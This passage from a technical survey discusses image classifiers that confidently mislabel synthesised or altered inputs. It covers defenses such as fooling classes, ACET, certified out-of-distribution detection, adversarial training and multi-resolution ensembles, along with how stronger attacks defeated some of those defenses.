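| ResNet-20 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 50.3 |
| ResNet-18 | 95.2 | 94.8 | 95.0 | 51.3 |
| VGG16 | 93.7 | 93.3 | 92.6 | 53.7 |

Carter and colleagues conclude that the selected pixels are valid statistical signals, meaning that they predict the class in both the training images and new images from the same dataset. Pixels can do this without showing anything a person would recognise. For example, blue near the edges is more common in photographs of planes than in photographs of frogs. Training rewards a network for using this pattern, which also holds in the test images because they come from the same collection.

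Many weak signals can also combine into a strong one. Suppose that 50 independent pixels each have a colour that is 1.1 times as likely in one class as in another. Together they favour the first class by 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117 to 1, a probability of 99%. If all 50 belong to the same patch of sky, they are not independent, and the real evidence is much weaker. A network that treats them as independent will be right more often than chance but far too confident.

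The retraining result may overstate how much information the selected pixels carry. The first network's prediction for the whole image determined which pixels were kept, so their positions may reveal that prediction. In an extreme case, a procedure that kept the top left corner of every plane and the top right corner of every car would let a new network tell them apart perfectly, even if the colours in those corners meant nothing. The random subsets don't have this problem, and networks trained on them still reached 50% to 54% accuracy, about five times the rate for guessing. Scattered pixels therefore carry some information about the class, though less than the selected subsets suggest.

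Some evidence indicates that the fragments also matter for whole images. The networks needed fewer pixels to reach a given confidence on images they misclassified than on images they classified correctly, even though they were initially less confident about the misclassified ones. This suggests that reliance on small fragments contributes to ordinary errors, but the evidence is only correlational.

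In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the word that seemed to matter least from a text input, as long as the system's answer stayed the same. One system had to answer the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a short paragraph. It gave the correct answer, the Colorado Springs experiments, with a confidence of 0.78. When they cut the question down to "did", its confidence in the same answer rose to 0.91.

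The shortened questions had about two words on average, both in the reading task and in a task with questions about pictures. When people were given the shortened questions, their accuracy on the picture task fell from 76% to 41%. Their score on the reading task, which gives credit for partly correct answers, fell from 81 to 32. People had little preference between these questions and ones shortened at random.

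Feng and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, since training had never taught these systems, which date from 2017, to be uncertain about a broken question. Statistical signals in the remaining input could also explain part of it. The paragraph about Tesla was still complete, and a system that has learned which phrases tend to be answers might find the right one with hardly any question. Similarly, if people often ask about the colour of flowers, "Flower?" next to a picture of a yellow flower is a reasonable cue for "yellow". Both explanations can be true, because a signal can be real and still justify much less confidence than the system assigns.

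### Testing a suspected cue on real inputs

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthesised images for exploration, not confirmation. An image synthesised for high confidence suggests which cue a network may be using, and changing that cue in real photographs shows whether the network uses it.

Suppose a search for "giant panda" produces a picture of green stalks with no animal in it, and the network gives it 99.99% confidence. The hypothesis is that bamboo raises the "giant panda" logit in ordinary photographs too. A test could go as follows:

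1. Write down the prediction before looking at any results: replacing bamboo with rocks will lower the panda logit, and adding bamboo behind another animal will raise it.
2. Collect photographs of pandas and black bears that played no part in forming the hypothesis.
3. Make a version of each photograph with bamboo in the background and another with rocks, leaving the animal untouched.
4. As a control, use the same editing tool to replace rocks with different rocks over an equally large area. This shows how much of the effect comes from the editing itself.
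5. Record the logits for every version and compare versions of the same photograph.

The following numbers are invented. They give the lead of the "giant panda" logit over the "black bear" logit, averaged over the photographs.

| Animal | With bamboo | With rocks |
|---|---|---|
| Giant panda | 9 | 6 |
| Black bear | −4 | −7 |

Bamboo adds 3 to the lead in both rows. If the control edits change the lead by only about 0.2, the network uses bamboo as a cue. Accuracy would not reveal this, because every animal gets the right label in every version. Confidence would barely reveal it either, because when the two classes are the only serious candidates, removing the bamboo lowers the confidence for pandas only from 0.9999 to 0.9975. The cue would matter in less clear photographs. If a distant bear among rocks had a lead of −1, adding bamboo would raise the lead to 2 and the confidence in "giant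 panda" from 0.27 to 0.88.

If bamboo made no difference in either row, the stalks in the synthesised image would probably work only at a strength or in an arrangement that photographs don't contain, as with f₁ at half contrast. If it made a difference only for the bears, the network might use bamboo mainly when it finds no clear panda. Photographs of partly hidden pandas could test that.

The edit has to look natural. Zimmermann and colleagues' covering squares are easy to apply to thousands of photographs, but a flat square is unlike anything in the training data, so a network may respond to the square as well as to the loss of what it covers. Some tests need no editing. Carter and colleagues suspect that a network which relies on the plate to recognise pizza will do badly on other round things on tables, and photographs of salads on the same plates would be enough to test this.

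With text, swapping a word is often a better test than deleting it. In one of Feng and colleagues' examples, the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", and the paragraph says that the Broncos practised at Stanford University and the Panthers at San Jose State. The first word deleted was "Broncos", and the system still answered "Stanford University" with about 90% confidence. That could mean that it ignores the team's name, or only that it guesses when the question names no team. Asking the same question about the Panthers would distinguish the two. If the system still answered "Stanford University", it would be ignoring the name in an ordinary, complete question. If it switched to San Jose State, it would be using the name, and the deletion would have shown only how it handles an incomplete question.

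## Retraining the network against such inputs

When a search finds images that a classifier confidently mislabels, the obvious response is to retrain the classifier on them with corrected labels. Good results on those same images then prove little, because the network may have learned to reject only those. A fair test is to run the search again on the retrained network. If it finds nothing, either no such images remain or this search can't find them.

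### A class for fooling images

The softmax has no output for "none of these", so Nguyen and colleagues added one. They evolved CPPN images against a network, put the images in a new class, trained a new network on the enlarged dataset, and then evolved images against the new network. The new class included images from the first and last generations of each run, so it contained crude early patterns as well as successful ones.

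On MNIST they repeated this until they had fifteen networks, counting the original. The second network trained on 6,000 fooling images and each later one on 1,000 more, until fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set. The retraining didn't help. The median confidence for newly evolved images was 72.5% on the fourth network and 76.1% on the seventh, but above 97% on all the others.

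On ImageNet, a single round seemed to work much better. The median confidence of CPPN images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, while the error rate on ordinary photographs stayed at 42.6%. The extra class had 9,000 images, about seven times as many as an ordinary class, and retraining without this imbalance had not prevented fooling. Nguyen and colleagues suspect the results differ between datasets because CPPN images are easier to tell from photographs than from handwritten digits.

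The retrained ImageNet network had probably learned what CPPN images look like, rather than what makes an image unrecognisable. It put 45 of 70 PicBreeder pictures in the fooling class, although people had bred them to resemble things. The fall to 11.7% is therefore weak evidence about other kinds of image. Nguyen and colleagues reran only the CPPN search, and gradient ascent or a search over individual pixels might have fooled the retrained network much more successfully.

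Gupta and colleagues tried the same remedy in 2025 on three networks, with 10,000 training images in the extra class. They retrained only the last layer. The table gives the median confidence each search reached before and after retraining.

| Network | Search | Queries per class before | Queries per class after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | CPPN | 2,000 | 2,000 | 90.81% | 83.97% |
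| AlexNet | Direct | 50,000 | 50,000 | 99.91% | 99.72% |
| AlexNet | SPOOF | 50,000 | 150,000 | 96.85% | 97.24% |
| ResNet-50 | CPPN | 2,000 | 2,000 | 51.62% | 60.05% |
| ResNet-50 | Direct | 50,000 | 50,000 | 79.51% | 2.60% |
| ResNet-50 | SPOOF | 50,000 | 150,000 | 98.02% | 99.72% |
| ViT-B/16 | CPPN | 2,000 | 2,000 | 79.48% | 75.42% |
| ViT-B/16 | Direct | 50,000 | 50,000 | 99.49% | 99.95% |
| ViT-B/16 | SPOOF | 50,000 | 150,000 | 99.61% | 99.99% |

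Where the budget stayed the same, the extra class made a large difference in only one of six cases, the direct encoding on ResNet-50. Even there, retraining may only have delayed success, since the direct encoding also seemed to fail on AlexNet in 2014 until a longer search succeeded. SPOOF's final figures don't show how much retraining slowed it, because its budget tripled.

The largest conflict with the earlier study is for CPPN images on AlexNet, where confidence fell only to 84.0% instead of 11.7%. The most likely reason is that the earlier layers were frozen. Retraining the last layer changes how the logits depend on the activations that enter it, but not the activations themselves. If a fooling image and a photograph of a starfish produce the same activations there, no last layer can give them different labels. Nguyen and colleagues retrained every layer, so their network could develop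 new features, such as a response to the unusually regular shading of CPPN images. The two studies also used different versions of AlexNet and different fooling images, so the frozen layers may not explain the whole gap.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that this kind of retraining offers no meaningful resilience. Their evidence supports that conclusion for retraining the last layer, but doesn't show how well SPOOF would work against a network retrained throughout. One reason to expect that it would still succeed is that the MNIST networks learned new features each time they were retrained and could still be fooled.

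### Low confidence around unfamiliar inputs

An extra class isn't the only way to express "none of these". A network can also give every ordinary class the same probability. Hein and colleagues trained networks to do this with a method they call adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), which minimises

(1/N) Σ −log p(yᵢ | xᵢ) + λ E[ max log pₖ(u) ]

The first term is the usual loss on the N training images xᵢ with labels yᵢ. The second is an average over noise images z. For each z, the maximum runs over all classes k and all images u that differ from z by at most ε in any pixel value. Finding this maximum means searching for a confident input, so training includes a short search of 40 steps and then lowers the network's confidence on the input found.

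Hein and colleagues made half the noise by shuffling the pixels of training images and the other half from random values, then blurred all of it. They set ε to 0.3. To test the result, they ran a longer search of 200 steps from fresh noise of the same kind. For comparison, they trained other networks for low confidence on the noise itself, without a search.

| Training set | Confidence after search, ordinary network | Trained on noise only | ACET | Lowest possible | Test error, ordinary | Test error, ACET |
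|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.000 | 0.102 | 0.162 | 0.1 | 0.51% | 0.66% |
| SVHN | 1.000 | 0.946 | 0.101 | 0.1 | 3.53% | 3.52% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 | 0.1 | 8.87% | 8.44% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.013 | 0.01 | 31.97% | 32.24% |

Training on noise alone was enough only for MNIST. On the other datasets, the networks gave the noise the lowest possible confidence, but the search still found nearby images with a confidence of about 0.95 or more. ACET removed most of these high-confidence images with almost no loss of accuracy.

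The protection didn't extend far beyond the noise used in training. The retrained CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on photographs of classrooms was 0.745, compared with 0.738 for an ordinary network. Multiplying noise by a large enough factor also still produced 99.9% confidence, as the theorem for ReLU networks predicts. Hein and colleagues then clipped these multiplied images to the valid range, which left them almost entirely white because the median factor was about 50. The CIFAR-10 network still gave more than 95% confidence to 3.4% of the clipped images, and the SVHN network, which did best in the table, did so for 50.2%.

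Later tests cast doubt on ACET even near the kind of image it trains on. A network that has learned to give the same output around an outlier (an unfamiliar training image) may have a gradient of exactly zero there, for example because every ReLU in a layer is off. Gradient ascent then stops, even if the network would classify a nearby image with high confidence. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, therefore started their searches from several points, including a lower-contrast version of each image, and added a search that needs no gradients.

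An ACET network trained for CIFAR-10 with natural photographs as outliers could distinguish CIFAR-10 images from house numbers by its confidence, with an AUROC of 99.3%. Changing each pixel value of the house numbers by at most 0.01 reduced this to 4.6%. An earlier attack on another ACET network, with changes of the same size, had reduced that network's AUROC only to 88.0%. The two networks had different designs and training outliers, so the attack may not explain the whole difference. However, networks that other researchers had trained this way and released also did far worse than their published results.

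### Proving a limit on confidence

A certificate replaces the search with a calculation that covers every image within some distance of a given one. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, calculate such limits with interval bound propagation:

1. Replace each pixel value x by the interval from x − ε to x + ε.
2. For each weighted sum in the next layer, find the largest possible value by taking the upper end of an interval where the weight is positive and the lower end where it is negative. Do the reverse for the smallest possible value.
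3. Apply the ReLU to both ends and repeat for each later layer.
4. At the output, calculate an upper bound dₖⱼ on class k's lead over each class j. The confidence then can't exceed the largest value, over all k, of 1 / Σⱼ exp(−dₖⱼ).

For example, if a and b both lie between 0.4 and 0.6, then 2a − b lies between 0.2 and 0.8. With ten classes and no lead greater than 1, the confidence is at most 0.23.

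The intervals may be much wider than the values the network can really produce. If two units both equal a, their difference is always 0, but the calculation treats them as independent and allows anything from −0.2 to 0.2. This slack builds up from layer to layer, so the method needs fairly shallow networks and has to reduce the bounds during training. Bitterwolf and colleagues add to the usual loss a multiple of

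log(D²/2 + 1)

averaged over the outliers, where D is the largest of the bounds dₖⱼ. The logarithm keeps this term manageable early in training, when D can be thousands of times larger than the classification loss.

This worked very well for the house numbers of SVHN. The AUROC could not fall below 97.3% on any of the three photograph collections tested, even if every unfamiliar photograph were changed in the worst possible way by up to 0.03 per pixel value. Accuracy was 96.3%, slightly higher than that of an ordinary network with a similar design.

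CIFAR-10 was harder because the outliers came from a huge collection of web images, including cars, dogs and other CIFAR-10 subjects. Forcing low confidence on all of them also lowered confidence on real CIFAR-10 images. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore applied the worst-case loss only to the 80% of outliers with the lowest bounds. The resulting network distinguished CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of 85.6%, guaranteed to stay above 42.3% under changes of 0.01. That guarantee is worse than guessing, but an attack reduced an ordinary network's AUROC to 13.0%.

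In this experiment, the certified and the ordinary CIFAR-10 network both reached 90.1% accuracy. Both had a design suited to interval bounds, however, so the comparison may understate the accuracy lost through certification. In Meinke and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary ResNet-18 reached 95.0% and a certified network of the 2020 kind only 87.4%.

Meinke and colleagues avoided most of this cost by dividing the work between two networks. A small certified network estimates the probability s that an image is familiar, and an ordinary classifier gives class probabilities qₖ. The combined output for K classes is

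pₖ = s qₖ + (1 − s) / K

Even if a search drives qₖ to 1, the confidence can't exceed s + (1 − s)/K. With ten classes and s certified to be at most 0.2, the confidence can't exceed 0.28. The combined CIFAR-10 classifier was 94.99% accurate, and its guaranteed AUROC against altered house numbers was 53.3%. The strongest attack lowered the AUROC to 54.1%, so the guarantee was close to the true worst case. For a classifier of nine kinds of animal in ImageNet photographs, the guaranteed AUROC against flowers, aircraft and cars ranged from 57.5% to 67.4%.

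The design also isn't subject to the theorem about infinite rays. The weights in the small network's last layer are all negative, and they multiply activations that are never negative. As these activations grow along a ray, s tends to 0 and the confidence in every class tends to 1/K. Meinke and colleagues' proof requires that the activations grow, which was true in every case they checked.

These certificates offer little protection against a search that starts from a blank canvas. A change of 0.01 is about two and a half brightness steps, whereas SPOOF can take a pixel from black to full brightness. A larger radius would not solve the problem. Every possible picture, including every photograph that should get high confidence, lies within 0.5 of a mid-grey square, so somebody would first have to define which pictures count as photographs. Even small changes remain a problem, since the detector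 of Stoica and colleagues still performed close to chance under attack.

### Adversarial training on real images

The methods so far change how a network treats unfamiliar images. Adversarial training uses only labelled photographs, but minimises the loss on the worst version of each:

E[ max L(x + δ, y) ]

where L is the usual loss for an image x with label y, and the maximum runs over all changes δ up to a chosen size. Although this training never mentions images of nothing in particular, it has a striking effect on what a search for high confidence finds.

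A linear two-class classifier shows why. Suppose that the average value of pixel i is mᵢ above mid-grey in one class and mᵢ below it in the other, and that δ can change each pixel by up to ε. A weight wᵢ with the right sign adds |wᵢ|mᵢ to the margin on average, and the worst change subtracts |wᵢ|ε. If mᵢ is smaller than ε, the worst change subtracts more than the pixel adds, so training pushes the weight towards zero. Only pixels with mᵢ greater than ε keep their weights. Gradient ascent changes pixels in proportion to their weights, so it now changes those on which the classes differ a lot, instead of thousands on which they differ slightly.

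No such simple calculation exists for a deep network, but Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues interpret their results in much the same way in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019). They reason that because small changes no longer affect the output, any change that does affect it has to be visible. They cite related work by Engstrom and colleagues (2019), in which raising single activations inside a robust network added recognisable features such as stripes.

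Santurkar and colleagues generated images by gradient descent on the loss for a chosen class, staying within a fixed distance of a starting image. Their ResNet-50 produced recognisable animals and objects without any smoothness penalty, frequency rule or pretrained generator. On ImageNet, the images had an Inception Score of 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time. This score is high when another network gives the images confident and varied labels. But their FID, where lower is better, was 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues attribute the mismatch to their images being in effect adversarial examples, which can also raise another network's confidence. The higher Inception Score therefore partly reflects confidence that exceeds the images' realism.

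The starting images also contributed to the results. Santurkar and colleagues drew each one from a normal distribution fitted to the photographs of the target class, so it already had typical colours and a blurred layout. Fort and Lakshminarayanan later started from plain grey, using an adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network that had led the robustness rankings. They describe the results as suggestive patterns, but not real images. Fine details such as eyes or fur in Santurkar and colleagues' 2019 images must still come largely from the classifier, since a normal distribution fitted to a whole class can't supply them in the right places. It is unclear how much of the rest came from the starting images.

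Researchers also disagree about what adversarial training changes inside the network. According to *MAGIC* (2022), some think the network learns more high-level features, while others think its gradients stay closer to the set of natural images. It is hard to tell from synthesised pictures which view is right, because gradient ascent should produce recognisable images under either.

These pictures show much more about what raises a robust network's score than about its invariances. A search that ends in a recognisable dog doesn't rule out an unrecognisable image with the same score, and people still fail to recognise many late-layer metamers of robust networks. The training objective requires invariance to changes smaller than ε, which can be too much if such a change alters what the picture shows.

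Adversarial training also does not guarantee that the visible features are the right ones. When Santurkar and colleagues trained a robust classifier only to tell horses from zebras, one version seemed to rely on the background, and maximising the "zebra" score did not turn the horse into a zebra. Grass and savannah differ by far more than ε, so adversarial training does not penalise the classifier for using them as cues.

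This method lowers accuracy much more than the methods that leave photographs unchanged do. The ImageNet network behind the 2019 pictures classified only 45% of photographs correctly, compared with 57% for AlexNet. *MAGIC* uses a "quasi-robust" classifier, trained against smaller changes, which keeps high accuracy and still has structured gradients. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) uses a robust classifier to steer a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise step by step, and reports better images than with an ordinary classifier. Researchers have also continued to study robust networks. In 2025, Tausani and colleagues chose an adversarially trained ResNet-50 for their search for invariances.

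### Several resolutions and several layers

Fort and Lakshminarayanan hoped to get the same benefits without adversarial training. They turned each 32 × 32 image into a stack of four copies, with resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, and added random noise, shifts and colour changes to each copy. They also noticed that an attack on a network's final output leaves most earlier layers responding to the original object. They therefore trained a separate linear classifier on each layer and combined the results with a rule they call CrossMax:

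1. From each layer's logits, subtract that layer's highest logit.
2. From each class's values, subtract the highest value that any layer gives the class.
3. For each class, use the third-highest value as the final score.

A single layer with an extreme logit can't decide the outcome under this rule. The best combination of networks tested kept about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 against AutoAttack, a standard set of adversarial attacks, with changes of up to 8/255. These results were among the best at the time.

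Fort and Lakshminarayanan also reran the search for confident images, starting from plain grey and taking 400 gradient steps. The search produced recognisable apples, girls and other classes on a multi-resolution CIFAR-100 network, but noise on an ordinary one. An ordinary network and an adversarially trained one both recognised the apple, whereas images made with either of those two networks were assigned the intended class only by the network that produced them. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took these images as support for the hypothesis that networks whose adversarial images make sense to people will also be robust.

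Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues tested that hypothesis with stronger attacks in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024). They trained single networks with the released code and measured accuracy on 100 images per dataset, adding improvements to the attack one at a time.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
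| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Gradient search with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| With the layers averaged instead of combined by CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| With gradients averaged over the random changes | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With further tuning and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Most of the apparent robustness came from gradient masking, in which nearby adversarial examples exist but the gradient no longer points towards them. The random changes made the loss extremely uneven from one evaluation to the next. CrossMax made this worse, perhaps because the layer that supplies the third-highest value can change with the image. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had intended this switching as a protection. Zhang and colleagues got around it by using a plain average of the layers to search for adversarial images, then testing those images on the full network.

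Fort found a bug in Zhang and colleagues' first evaluation that had allowed changes ten times larger than the limit. The table gives their corrected results. They now recommend saving the finished images and checking them with a separate program. They didn't test the larger combinations behind the 72% figure or the adversarially trained versions, because those models were not public.

A search can produce recognisable images even when the network has weak robustness, because creating an image from a grey canvas involves much larger changes than altering the label of a photograph. The search from grey takes many steps, and the random shifts and noise average out much of the fine detail. The low-resolution copies also favour broad patterns, because each value in the 4 × 4 copy depends on a block of about 64 pixels and its gradient spreads over the whole block. The network's input stage therefore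 works much like a prior, and it may account for some of the apple's recognisable shape. A small, precisely chosen change can still alter the label of a photograph.

Zhang and colleagues' attacks show that recognisable results from one search are no evidence that other searches will fail. Because the attacks began with photographs, they don't show whether a search could find an unrecognisable image that this network classifies with near-certain confidence. The multi-resolution idea has since proved more useful for making pictures than for defending classifiers, and Fort and Whitaker built Direct Ascent Synthesis on it in 2025.
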